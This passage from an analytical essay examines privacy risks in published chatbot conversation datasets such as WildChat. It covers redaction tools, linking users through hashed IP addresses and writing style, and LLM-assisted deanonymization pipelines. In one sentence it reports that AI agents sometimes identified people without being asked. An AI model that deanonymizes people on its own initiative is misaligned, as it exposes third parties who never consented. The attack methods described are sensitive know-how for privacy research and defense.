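Curators could therefore limit a release to links that users had evidently posted in public themselves. The dataset would be smaller and skewed towards conversations that people wanted to show off, but curators could then truthfully say that users had shared them publicly. Before each new version, curators could also drop conversations whose links no longer work. Some links will have stopped working because the company, rather than the user, removed them, but losing those conversations seems a minor drawback.

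The theory is hard to apply mainly because share links are too new to have settled norms. Anthropic treats sharing a conversation as publishing it, while many users seem to treat it as sending a message.

### What 300 ChatGPT users considered appropriate

The survey by Tran and colleagues, presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), is some of the best evidence on these norms. All 300 participants used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each read 30 scenarios that varied seven details at random: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had consented or known, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether personal identifiers had been removed. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, both from 0 to 100.

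This produced 9,000 ratings on each scale. The researchers then estimated how much each detail affected the ratings, adjusting for some people's tendency to rate everything lower than others do.

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Personal identifiers left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
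| Purpose is a public dataset for AI research, instead of improving users' experience | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.39 (not significant) |
| Only health conversations, instead of all conversations | −0.44 (not significant) | +1.26 (not significant) |

These effects are small. Removing all three safeguards would lower appropriateness by about 7.5 points, while the ratings had a standard deviation of 31. Ratings across all scenarios averaged 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern, so participants mostly disapproved whatever the scenario's details.

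The recipient made no detectable difference either, which fits poorly with contextual integrity, a theory that treats the recipient as essential. Participants rated a hospital and an insurance company almost the same. They may have objected to any outsider reading their conversations, or they may have stopped noticing individual details after reading a dozen similar paragraphs. Every recipient was an organisation or a professional researcher, so the survey did not test the difference between a friend and a stranger, and no scenario involved a link that the user had created.

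The survey is good evidence against a curator's assumption that users won't mind. It is weaker evidence about people who posted their conversations deliberately, and its sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the American population. Respondents' stated attitudes may also differ from their behaviour. 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, yet nearly half had asked ChatGPT for health advice. That doesn't prove their concern is insincere, since people also tell doctors things they want kept private.

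Curators could learn from an accurate survey what users expect when they press the button, but the survey could not settle the ethical question, because a majority's approval would not make it right to expose the pharmacist. In a more direct study, researchers would show people the links they had created and ask who each was for and which conversations they would accept in a public dataset.

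## What automatic redaction removes and what it misses

Curators usually redact conversations before releasing them, whether users agreed to publication or only created a share link. Software does nearly all of this work, because a person reading one conversation a minute would need about eight working years to read a million. The private information a dataset exposes therefore depends largely on what the software can recognise.

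### How the software finds personal identifiers

WildChat's curators based their redaction on Presidio. They added their own rules and used spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, to find names.

Pattern rules, the simplest method, search for text in a known format. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain. A payment card number has a limited range of lengths, and its last digit is calculated from the others, so the software can check that digit and ignore most other long numbers. These rules work well when people write in the expected format, but they miss an address typed as "ania at example dot com".

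Names have no fixed format, so the software finds them with a named-entity recognition model, which is trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model estimates from each word and its neighbours whether the word belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation. Such models work only in the languages they were trained on, so ShareChat's curators dropped conversations in languages that Presidio did not cover.

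*Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) explains that Presidio also uses nearby words as evidence, such as "phone" before a row of digits, and gives each possible identifier a confidence score. The curator sets the minimum score for masking. Lowering it catches more identifiers but also masks more ordinary words.

Passwords and access keys need a separate scan. An access key is a long string that lets a program use someone's account with an online service. For the later WildChat release, the curators used TruffleHog, which searches for keys in the formats that known services use.

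For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues say they instead made their "best efforts" to remove whole conversations that contained personal identifiers, but they report no error rate. Removing a conversation also removes the revealing context around a name. But if the software misses the name, the whole conversation is released unmasked. A thorough filter would also discard a large part of the dataset.

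Curators can check any of these methods by reading a sample. If they read 200 conversations and find no missed identifiers, about 1.5 per cent of the whole dataset could still contain them, or 15,000 conversations in a million.

### One message after redaction

Suppose the pharmacist returns a week later with a message to her manager. This text is also invented:

> can you make this sound less angry? Hi Declan, you can reach me on 085 555 0142 or ania.k@example.com. I start at the clinic on Monday. Siobhan will cover my evenings, I did the same for her after her miscarriage. I'm the one who reported the missing codeine in January so please don't tell head office I'm the problem. The rota login is still harbour / Tide-4471. thanks, ania

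The table shows a plausible result.

| Detail | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number and email address | Pattern rules match both | Masked |
| Declan and Siobhan | Name recognition finds both | Masked |
| "ania", in lower case at the end | Name recognition misses it | Stays |
| Rota login | The key scan finds no known format | Stays |
| Clinic, miscarriage and codeine report | None of the tools looks for these | Stays |

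Better software would catch the name and perhaps the login. The message would still identify her to her colleagues, because everyone at the pharmacy knows who reported the missing codeine. A colleague who came across it would learn that she was attending a clinic and that Siobhan had miscarried. Strangers would have to work out which pharmacy it was, but AI agents that search the web can now help with that.

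### What remained in WildChat

*Trust No Bot* is the most detailed study of what redaction left behind. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, which its curators had already redacted with Presidio. They took one conversation per hashed IP address, so that heavy users would not dominate, and left out very short conversations and those with repeated openings. They then ran a second detector, a commercial Microsoft Azure service, which flagged personal identifiers in over 70 per cent of the queries.

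To find out what people were doing when they disclosed things, the researchers read 300 conversations and listed 21 tasks, such as translation and code editing. GPT-4 then assigned tasks to each of the 5,000 conversations and labelled sensitive topics, including health, sex, money and job applications.

The researchers checked 20 conversations for each label. The task labels were right 89.2 per cent of the time on average, and the researchers discarded three that scored below 70 per cent. They discarded one topic label for the same reason, and the remaining topic labels averaged 87 per cent. The check covered only conversations that had received a label, so it cannot show how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

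Almost 15 per cent of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic that is not a personal identifier, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Healthcare alone accounted for 4.1 per cent of conversations. An identifier detector does not reliably locate these disclosures. Azure flagged fewer than half of the conversations on topics such as hobbies and fan fiction.

Azure also detected identifiers in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of code-editing requests. Both rates are below the overall figure but arguably more worrying, because people who want a translation or a bug fix usually paste in an existing document, along with any real names in it.

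### Why 70 per cent overstates the exposure

Most of Azure's flags were names of people and organisations. An organisation's name may reveal nothing about the user, who may just be asking how to use a company's software. Many of the people named are fictional. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found fiction in more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations. Heavy users produced much of it, so taking one conversation per address made fictional names less common in the sample but did not eliminate them.

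Azure also made plain mistakes, such as labelling fragments of code as web addresses. The researchers dropped its categories for passport and national identity numbers because these labels were so often wrong, although one number labelled as a passport number was real.

The rarer categories are better evidence of harm. The researchers found that almost all the email, postal and IP addresses had been flagged correctly, and many belonged to real people. None of the supposed international bank account numbers was genuine, but most were access keys or similar tokens. The share of conversations that expose a real person is therefore probably well below 70 per cent, but the study's data can't show how far below. Even a careful reader often couldn't tell whether the woman in an erotic story is invented or someone the user knows.

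The results also may not hold for users of other chatbots. Some people may have chosen WildChat's service for its anonymity or to avoid a ban from OpenAI, which would inflate the amount of erotica and the number of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The study covered only English conversations.

Sensitive disclosures also occur outside WildChat. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to examine 1,242,109 user messages from unredacted ChatGPT histories, and the model found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. Users stated an age in only 1.5 per cent of messages and a gender in 0.3 per cent. They mostly revealed personal information in passing, while asking for help with their studies, money, relationships or health. The study counted messages and used its own categories, so its percentages are not directly comparable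 with those from WildChat.

The *Trust No Bot* researchers notified WildChat's curators of the sensitive examples before publishing, and the curators then removed more data. This is a good argument for openness, since outsiders found errors the curators had missed, but the people in those conversations had already been exposed.

### Pasted work and live passwords

Much of what people paste into a chatbot comes from their jobs. Examples in *Trust No Bot* include a business email about a negotiated price and a code file whose header gave a developer's full name and work email address. The paper gives no reliable figure for how common pasted messages are, because the researchers discarded the topic label for quoted emails and messages.

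Programmers also paste in passwords and keys. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined WildChat's coding conversations from 2023 and 2024 for these credentials. Of 209 conversations flagged as suspicious, 111 contained them. Users had supplied 34 distinct keys. Some still worked, so anyone who had downloaded the dataset could have used them.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions in which people used AI agents for security work. In the most common kind of leak, a user pasted in a whole settings file, with keys for several services, and told the agent to carry on from a failed run. Users also pasted in the internal names of an organisation's computers or storage in 1,758 sessions, which may overlap with the sessions that leaked keys. Redaction software built for personal details may ignore these names because they don't identify individuals,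 but they could help an intruder.

The owner of a leaked key can cancel it, which isn't possible with a leaked diagnosis. Curators who find a working key should therefore delete it from the dataset and also try to warn the owner or the service that issued it.

### Whether language models redact better

Redaction tools have improved since the first WildChat release. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial documents in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal detail. Recall is the share of personal details that a detector finds. The overall score, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of the detector's flags that are correct.

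| Detector | Overall score, out of 1 | Recall on the most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small open model | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, an open model built for redaction | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive details included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found only 2 per cent of partial mentions, such as an initial with a surname, compared with 84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

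This comparison is somewhat unfair to Presidio, which was not designed to find many of the 51 types. The results may also overstate how well the language models perform. Vats and colleagues generated the documents with a language model, and they acknowledge that it may have mentioned illnesses and religions more plainly than people do. The language model that Mollaeefar and colleagues used on real shared conversations missed private information that experts later found.

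Language models also help with languages that older tools handle badly. In all 25 languages, the two large models scored highest and Presidio scored lowest. Pattern rules are still useful alongside a language model. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, combined the two for 13 regional settings where training data is scarce. The combination scored 17 per cent higher than language models alone and 82 per cent higher than specially trained name recognisers.

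A detector can achieve perfect recall by masking every word, so a fair test must also penalise needless masking. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 documents, most of them based on real ones. Its score is roughly the number of details a detector correctly masks, divided by the sum of the number it should have masked and penalties for masking too much. If a document has ten details that should be masked, and the detector masks nine of them and two harmless phrases, the score is 9 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.75. The large language models averaged 0.71, and the best small models 0.58.

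On a subset of 48 documents, the large models scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for the pooled decisions of 85 human volunteers. The volunteers masked 89.4 per cent of the details that Brynjólfsson and colleagues considered unsafe in any setting, but only 47.7 per cent of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some volunteers masked nearly all of the context-dependent details, and others hardly any.

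For conversation datasets, that disagreement matters more than how the models rank. The phrase "the only evening pharmacist" is harmless in a job advert but revealing in a letter about alcohol treatment. If people cannot agree on whether to mask such phrases, better software will not settle the question, so the curator has to choose a policy and explain it.

Redacting with a large model also costs more and may mean sending unredacted conversations to another company. For WildChat, sharing them is of little concern if that company is OpenAI, whose models produced the replies. Other curators can run an open model on their own computers and accept more errors.

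### What masking costs researchers

Masking personal details makes conversations less useful, but how much less depends on the detail. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) tested which details researchers could remove from WildChat prompts without spoiling the chatbot's answer. With one small OpenAI model, they could remove 691 of 804 details outright, including 135 of the 152 names. The rest had to stay, at least in a vaguer form. Only six of the 804 details concerned health, and the researchers could remove three of them.

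These results suggest that curators can mask most names without much affecting research that replays the prompts through a new model. But someone studying how people ask for sick leave needs to know about the illness, and a scholar of fan fiction needs the characters' names. Wrongly masked words can also distort a study without anyone noticing. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which compares redaction tools on CVs, therefore measures both how many personal details each tool finds and how many ordinary business terms it leaves intact. Curators could publish both figures for a sample of their own data.

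Dataset publishers could also replace real names with invented ones. The text would read naturally, and a stranger could not easily tell which names were real ones that the software had missed. Replacing names would not help with the codeine report.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes the same difficulty with its participants' chatbot dialogues, which the participants had agreed might be shared after anonymisation. One participant had described becoming an assistant professor in 2018, starting a popular online course in 2020 and moving to a company in early 2023. The researchers could mask the course's topic and the company's name, but the sequence of dates and jobs still pointed to one person, and removing it would have left little worth sharing. With conversations like this one or the pharmacist's, curators would probably do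 better to withhold the whole text than to keep adding placeholders.

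## Linking conversations by metadata and writing style

Even if the pharmacist's letter were perfectly redacted, it would still be in the same dataset as her other conversations, and WildChat's metadata make them easy to link. If a curator releases only the text, readers can still try to link conversations by their wording and subject.

### Hashed addresses and browser headers

The WildChat paper acknowledges that hashed IP addresses and browser headers could link a user's conversations, but the dataset's curators do not consider it feasible to trace a conversation to an individual. Whether they are right depends partly on how they made the hashes.

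Although a hash cannot easily be reversed, an attacker who knows that it came from a limited set of inputs can hash every possible input until one matches. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warn in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that this works on IP addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. They say it takes only seconds for Social Security numbers. IPv4, the older but still common type of IP address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, roughly four times the number of possible Social Security numbers.

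Someone who already knows the address has to hash only that one. The pharmacy's owner, for example, could hash the address of the shop's internet connection and search the dataset for everything staff had typed there.

A secret key prevents both attacks. The curator combines the key with each address before hashing, so nobody without the key can reproduce the hashes. If the curator destroys the key when collection ends, even the curator can no longer check a guessed address.

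WildChat's curators do not appear to have explained whether they used a key in the hashing. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026), a study of how recognisable people's prompts are, identifies the hash function as SHA-256, but keyed and unkeyed SHA-256 hashes look the same. Ai2 does not describe the hashing on its page about the dataset. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives only the hashing's purpose, which is to protect privacy while letting researchers study one user's conversations together.

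A recovered IP address usually points to a household or workplace. To learn the person's name, an attacker would need someone else's records, such as those of the internet provider or a website where the person has an account. The curators' claim is therefore reasonable for most strangers, but not for an employer or relative who already knows the address.

Hashing with a key does not prevent linking, because the same address still produces the same string. The FTC staff consider this the main problem with hashes, since a company can use them to follow a person over time without knowing the original value. They cite the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that allegedly sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. According to the agency, Facebook could undo the hashing and so learned who was seeking counselling.

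Deng and colleagues, who curate WildChat, made its conversations especially easy to link by building a public search website. Clicking any hashed address on the site lists every conversation from that address. As a demonstration, they searched for a sentence that an earlier study of journalists had quoted from WildChat. The search returned one conversation, and clicking its hashed address brought up all 15 of the user's conversations that the study had analysed. They also searched for redacted conversations containing the words "Visa Officer" and found a user who appeared to work for an immigration firm and had disclosed clients' sensitive information.

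These examples show that linking can expose misconduct that a single conversation would not. They also show that when a researcher quotes one distinctive sentence, readers can use it to find everything else its author typed from the same address.

A hashed address may cover several people, or only some of one person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks, such as those with conversations from more than three countries or in more than three languages. This excluded only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) combined the hashed address with the browser headers, which can separate members of a household who use different devices. To account for people who use several addresses, *AI Fiction in the Wild* joined addresses in the same location that had very similar conversations,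 which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

### How software compares writing

Stylometry measures writing habits to tell authors apart. One standard method counts character n-grams, which are sequences of n characters. When n is four, "thanks" contains "than", "hank" and "anks". These counts capture spelling mistakes, abbreviations and punctuation habits, and the method works in any language.

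Most fragments are too common to distinguish anyone, so the software usually applies a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight = (times the fragment occurs in the conversation) × log(N ÷ n₁)

N is the number of conversations in the collection, and n₁ is the number that contain the fragment. In a collection of 100,000 conversations, the logarithm is about 0.7 for a fragment found in half of them and 9.2 for a fragment found in only ten conversations. A rare misspelling therefore gets much more weight than the word "please".

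An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. Embeddings reflect meaning more than spelling, so two requests for help with a sick-leave letter may have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

Both methods turn a conversation into a list of numbers, so software can measure how far apart two conversations are. A common measure for two lists a and b is cosine distance, 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 0 when the lists have the same proportions. In nearest-neighbour matching, the software finds the known conversation closest to an anonymous one and attributes both to the same author. If even the closest is not close enough, it labels the author unknown.

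In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested authorship attribution on 100,000 bloggers, far more authors than in most earlier work. Chatbot users are harder to recognise. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 335 words for the blog posts and 45 for the users' side of WildChat conversations. Each blogger had about 24 posts, while each WildChat user in the paper's sample had seven conversations. Messages to a chatbot also tend to be instructions, which leave less room for personal style than a blog post. If a user pastes in someone else's email, the software measures that person's style along with the user's.

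### Recognising a user from a list

Patel and colleagues found that short messages can still be distinctive. They took 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 WildChat users, treating each hashed address as a user. In each round, they trained classifiers on 16 messages from each of about 828 of these users, then tested them on other messages from the same users. The best classifier identified the right user 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

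This result overstates how well the method would work on an anonymous message, because the classifier chose from a list that always included the author. It did much worse when the researchers tested whether it could also reject people who weren't on the list. With the threshold set to accept 1 per cent of these strangers, the best word-based method accepted only 16.6 per cent of genuine messages.

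The sample may also have been unusually easy to link, because it favoured the most active addresses and the researchers' filters did not target repeated templates. A person who pastes the same instructions into every conversation is easy to recognise, but linking that person's conversations tells us little about how easily other people's can be linked.

### PromptAnonBench

Pham and colleagues designed a more realistic test, PromptAnonBench. It concerns proxy services, which forward people's messages to an AI company without their names or IP addresses. The company can still read the messages, and it may have older conversations from the same people under their real names. The researchers asked how often the company could match the forwarded messages to the older conversations.

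The researchers used conversations from WildChat and an earlier, smaller version of SWE-chat. For WildChat, they treated each combination of a hashed address and two browser headers as one user, and kept only conversations with three OpenAI models that made up most of the last year of collection. They removed exact duplicates. They also removed conversations from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters, because these were probably automated. For SWE-chat, they identified users by their accounts or code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They deleted usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from the messages so that these could not reveal the user.

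The researchers sorted each dataset by date, then used the most recent quarter as the anonymous conversations and the earlier three quarters as the company's named histories. This is a better test than a random split, where the software might match two messages from the same afternoon. The researchers also varied which part of the earlier conversations the company had.

Some authors of anonymous conversations had no earlier history, so the company had to recognise its customers and also reject strangers. Two rates measure this:

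- Detection and identification rate = known users with at least one conversation correctly attributed ÷ all known users in the test
- False acceptance rate = unknown users with at least one conversation wrongly attributed to a known user ÷ all unknown users in the test

A looser threshold raises both rates. Pham and colleagues' main comparison allows a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent. They tried four-character n-grams and embeddings from Google, with three matching methods.

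They also tested whether software could sort the anonymous conversations by author without any named histories. For each conversation, precision is the share of its group that the same author wrote, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that ended up in the group:

precision = |C ∩ A| ÷ |C|  recall = |C ∩ A| ÷ |A|

C is the group and A is the set of all the author's conversations. Suppose the pharmacist has four conversations, and the software puts three of them in a group with two by strangers. For each of those three, precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, and recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The researchers averaged precision (P) and recall (R) over all conversations, then combined the averages into a score called BCubed F, which is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

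| | SWE-chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations after cleaning | 3,989 | 172,509 |
| Users after cleaning | 146 | 25,357 |
| Known users in the attribution test | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Known users with a correct attribution, at 10% false acceptance | About 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| The same for random guessing | No more than 5% | No more than 1% |
| Score for grouping by author, out of 1 | About 0.45–0.6 | About 0.4–0.5 |

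For grouping, the simple baselines, such as putting every conversation in its own group, scored about 0.1 to 0.3.

The SWE-chat result is striking, but it comes from about 30 people, so each of them accounts for more than three percentage points. They also had about 27 conversations each, and one correct attribution was enough to count a person as identified. The WildChat result is weaker but more informative about ordinary chatbot users. At this threshold, the attack missed nine in ten known users but still did at least ten times as well as guessing.

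Older histories made attribution harder on both datasets. More history did not always help the company, because it also added more people who could be mistaken for the author.

The WildChat figures may understate the risk, because the user labels are unreliable. If someone moved house between the two periods, the researchers would count that person as two users. If the software correctly recognised the writer, the match would then be recorded as a false acceptance.

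### Why most matches could be wrong

A false acceptance rate of 10 per cent can make most matches wrong when most of the people in the data are strangers. Suppose a company tries to match 10,000 anonymous users, of whom 1,000 are its customers and 9,000 are not. If it correctly identifies 10 per cent of the customers and falsely accepts 10 per cent of the strangers, roughly as in the WildChat test, it makes 100 correct matches and 900 false ones. Only one in ten of its matches is correct, and the company cannot tell which.

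Even at the rates found for SWE-chat, the false matches could outnumber the correct ones. If the company correctly identified 60 per cent of its customers, it would have 600 correct matches and 900 false ones. The calculation leaves out cases where the software mistakes one customer for another.

The proportion of strangers matters as much as the software. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 strangers, the same 10 per cent rates would give 100 correct matches and 100 false ones. An attacker could also narrow the field by location or date, or use the software only to draw up a shortlist for a person to check. Such a list may provide quite useful leads even if 90 per cent of it is wrong, although it would be useless as proof.

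Wrong matches can do harm too. An insurer could deny someone coverage, or an employer could fire them, because of a stranger's conversation about alcohol treatment, and they might never learn why.

### Rewriting the text to hide the author

Curators could in principle rewrite conversations before release to remove the author's writing habits. Pham and colleagues tested several methods, including StyleRemix, which rewrites text along chosen dimensions of style. They set it to make every message formal and in the active voice. Another tool, from the anonymity service OpenAnonymity, replaces names of people, places and projects with placeholders and tones down emoji, unusual capitalization and catchphrases.

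Neither OpenAnonymity's tool nor StyleRemix meaningfully reduced the share of users with a correct attribution. Both kept most of the meaning, according to a language model that rated the results from 1 to 5. OpenAnonymity's tool averaged about 4.8, and StyleRemix averaged 4.5 on SWE-chat and 4.2 on WildChat. A more drastic method replaced words at random under a formal privacy guarantee. It made the SWE-chat conversations unintelligible, with an average rating of 1.6, but the attack still identified about 40 to 50 per cent of known users.

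The researchers' own method, PromptEmbad, leaves the user's words unchanged and adds a message designed to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about something else. It disrupted grouping more than the other methods did but barely affected attribution. It would also be of little use in a published dataset, because anyone could delete the added message.

Patel and colleagues were more hopeful about rewriting. When a language model completely paraphrased every test message, their best classifier's accuracy fell from 64.2 to 42.9 per cent. The classifier was still right hundreds of times more often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the fingerprint disappears entirely under paraphrase.

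The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different measures. Patel and colleagues counted single messages, whereas Pham and colleagues counted a user as identified if any one of their conversations revealed who they were. A rewriting tool can hide a user's identity in most of their conversations and still fail on the second measure. That measure is more relevant to people whose whole history is in a dataset.

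### Whether the software recognises style or topic

Rewriting conversations to disguise writing style may also fail because the software used to link them is recognising what people write about. If someone asks about the same rare engine every week, their conversations are easy to link even when the prose is neutral.

Patel and colleagues attribute their results to stable habits of wording, since a method based on word counts did better than embeddings. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* cites some independent evidence of such habits from work on WildChat, in which users' patterns of expression settled within their first three to five conversations. But word counts also record topics. Replacing adjectives and adverbs with synonyms had almost no effect on the classifier, as one would expect if it relied heavily on the nouns and verbs that the test left unchanged. When Patel and colleagues used only ten general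 measures of style, such as sentence length and the proportion of punctuation, accuracy dropped to 24.9 per cent.

Embeddings probably depend on topic even more. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tried to determine whether particular journalists had written particular news articles. Comparing embeddings worked poorly, and they suggest that embeddings are better suited to comparing topics than fine differences in style. In SWE-chat, where embeddings did well, developers often return to the same project. Removing the project's name still leaves the problem it solves and the way its code is organised.

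A cleaner test would train the software on a person's coding questions and see whether it recognised that person's letters. None of these studies did that, so the contribution of style alone remains uncertain. From the evidence, I think topic explains much of the software's ability to recognise a person, and wording adds something.

Curators can use software to change the pharmacist's punctuation without much loss to research. But if her conversations are linked by her late shifts, small town and clinic, curators can't hide the link without deleting what the conversations are about.

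### What an outsider would need

The attacker in PromptAnonBench is an AI company that has chat histories linked to its customers' names. OpenAI could in principle compare WildChat with its own users' accounts, although it has little obvious reason to. Someone who has only downloaded the dataset could group conversations by probable author, but would have no named histories to compare them with.

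To identify who wrote a set of linked conversations, an outsider would need other writing by that person under their real name, a manageable list of candidates, and some way to confirm a match. The other writing would ideally also be messages to a chatbot, since people write differently in emails and forum posts.

Zhang and Zhang's experiment shows how much the named samples matter. They gave an AI agent anonymous news articles and asked it for 20 possible authors. When the agent had to find candidates through web searches and its own knowledge, its list included the true author for only 1.2 per cent of articles. This rose to 78.1 per cent when it had a prepared database of authors and their earlier articles. Such a database is fairly easy to build for journalists, who publish under their own names, but few people publish their chatbot conversations that way.

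The developers in SWE-chat are the main exception, because Baumann and colleagues collected their sessions from public code repositories, many of which belong to identifiable accounts. A stranger may not need stylometry to identify them, and could use their sessions as named samples to compare with anonymous coding conversations elsewhere. None of these experiments tested matching across datasets, which would probably be harder than matching within one.

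Someone who knows the user may have far fewer candidates to consider than a stranger would. The pharmacist's manager, for example, has her emails and may already suspect that she wrote a particular conversation, so he has only one candidate to check. But he should probably not trust a match on style, because Patel and colleagues had weak results in rejecting text by people who were not among the candidates. He would learn more from the details about her job in the conversation.

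### What curators can change

Curators can make linking harder, with little loss to research, by replacing each hashed address with a random number. Because the number isn't computed from the address, nobody could recover the address by guessing. Researchers could still follow a user over time or, as *Trust No Bot* did, sample one conversation per address.

To limit linking, curators could give each user a new number every month. Researchers could still study how someone uses a chatbot over several weeks, but readers could no longer collect two years of a person's conversations by looking up one number. This would hamper studies of long-term change, which are among the more valuable uses of the data. Browser headers seem easier to give up, since few studies need to know which phone someone used.

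Removing the hash would meaningfully help the minority of WildChat users with more than one conversation. The grouping results show that readers could still link some conversations through the text, but that method is far from perfect, while a shared hash links conversations from one address immediately and without special software.

The improvement would be much smaller for conversations already released, because anyone with an older copy could find the same conversations in it and restore the original hashes. Curators therefore need to decide before the first release how to link users' conversations.

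## Identifying people from what they say

A stranger can rarely identify someone from their writing style, but the pharmacist's conversations also contain facts about her life that a stranger can look up, such as her job, town and shifts. People were being identified this way in supposedly anonymous records long before chatbots existed. Two datasets released in 2006 show how little information it takes.

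### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published three months of its users' web searches for academics to study. The release held 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, according to a complaint to the FTC in the World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006). AOL identified each account only by a number, but used the same number for all of that account's searches.

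AOL user 4417749 searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people called Arnold, and for house sales in one local subdivision. The New York Times traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognised them when a reporter read some out to her (quoted in Schneier on Security, *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, 2006). She often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who identified her without asking her about the searches might have thought the illnesses were her own.

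AOL soon removed the file, called the release a "screw-up" and said nobody had properly vetted it. By then other websites had copies, as eWEEK's *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill* reported.

That October Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It assured the public that subscribers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* by asking how many ratings someone would need to know to pick out a subscriber's whole record.

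Their software compared the known ratings with every record, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if its score was much higher than the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. For 68 per cent of records, two ratings were enough if the dates were no more than three days out.

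A colleague could learn that much from a chat about films. To see whether a stranger could too, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen public profiles from the film website IMDb and found very strong matches for two of them. They kept the sample small because of IMDb's terms of service, so the result doesn't show how many people a larger search would have found.

A few details can together identify someone even if none of them is unique, as Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) put it in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*. They note that 33 bits of information can single out anyone alive. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

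The same arithmetic applies to the pharmacist. Suppose that Ireland has 5 million people, that one in 1,000 is a pharmacist, and that one in 1,000 lives in her town. If the two facts are independent, the expected number of pharmacists in the town is:

5,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 5

Only one of the five is the evening pharmacist. To learn that person's name, a reader needs outside information, such as a staff page on the pharmacy's website.

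### What language models changed

The Netflix attack needed a table of ratings. To identify someone from free text, a person had to read it, notice the useful details and look them up, as the reporter did, and few people would spend a day doing that to a stranger.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the task of identifying a text's author into four stages that language models can now do. The models extract details that might identify the author, search for people who fit, compare the best candidates with the text, and assign the match a confidence level. An attacker can then keep only the high-confidence matches. The models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but the researchers' agent cost only $1 to $4 per profile.

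AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the steps used to identify someone, such as summarising a text and searching for a publication, are also ordinary research tasks. Lermen and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about blocking this kind of misuse. Agents may even identify people without being asked, as Ko, Jeong and colleagues found in some of the tests in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026).

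### The Anthropic interviews

Much of the evidence about real people comes from one dataset. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. The company recruited them through crowdworker platforms, and its model Claude interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. All consented to the public release of their transcripts, which Anthropic partly redacted. This is not strictly a conversation dataset, because the participants were answering an interviewer's questions.

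In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the interviews with scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. A language model picked out 24 of the 125 interviews as mentioning published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each candidate. The rating was very high for seven interviews. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six, rejecting the other because its project was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

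Finding a paper does not always identify the speaker, who may be any of several co-authors. But some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. Being identified could harm the scientists in the dataset, some of whom had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, while others had described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

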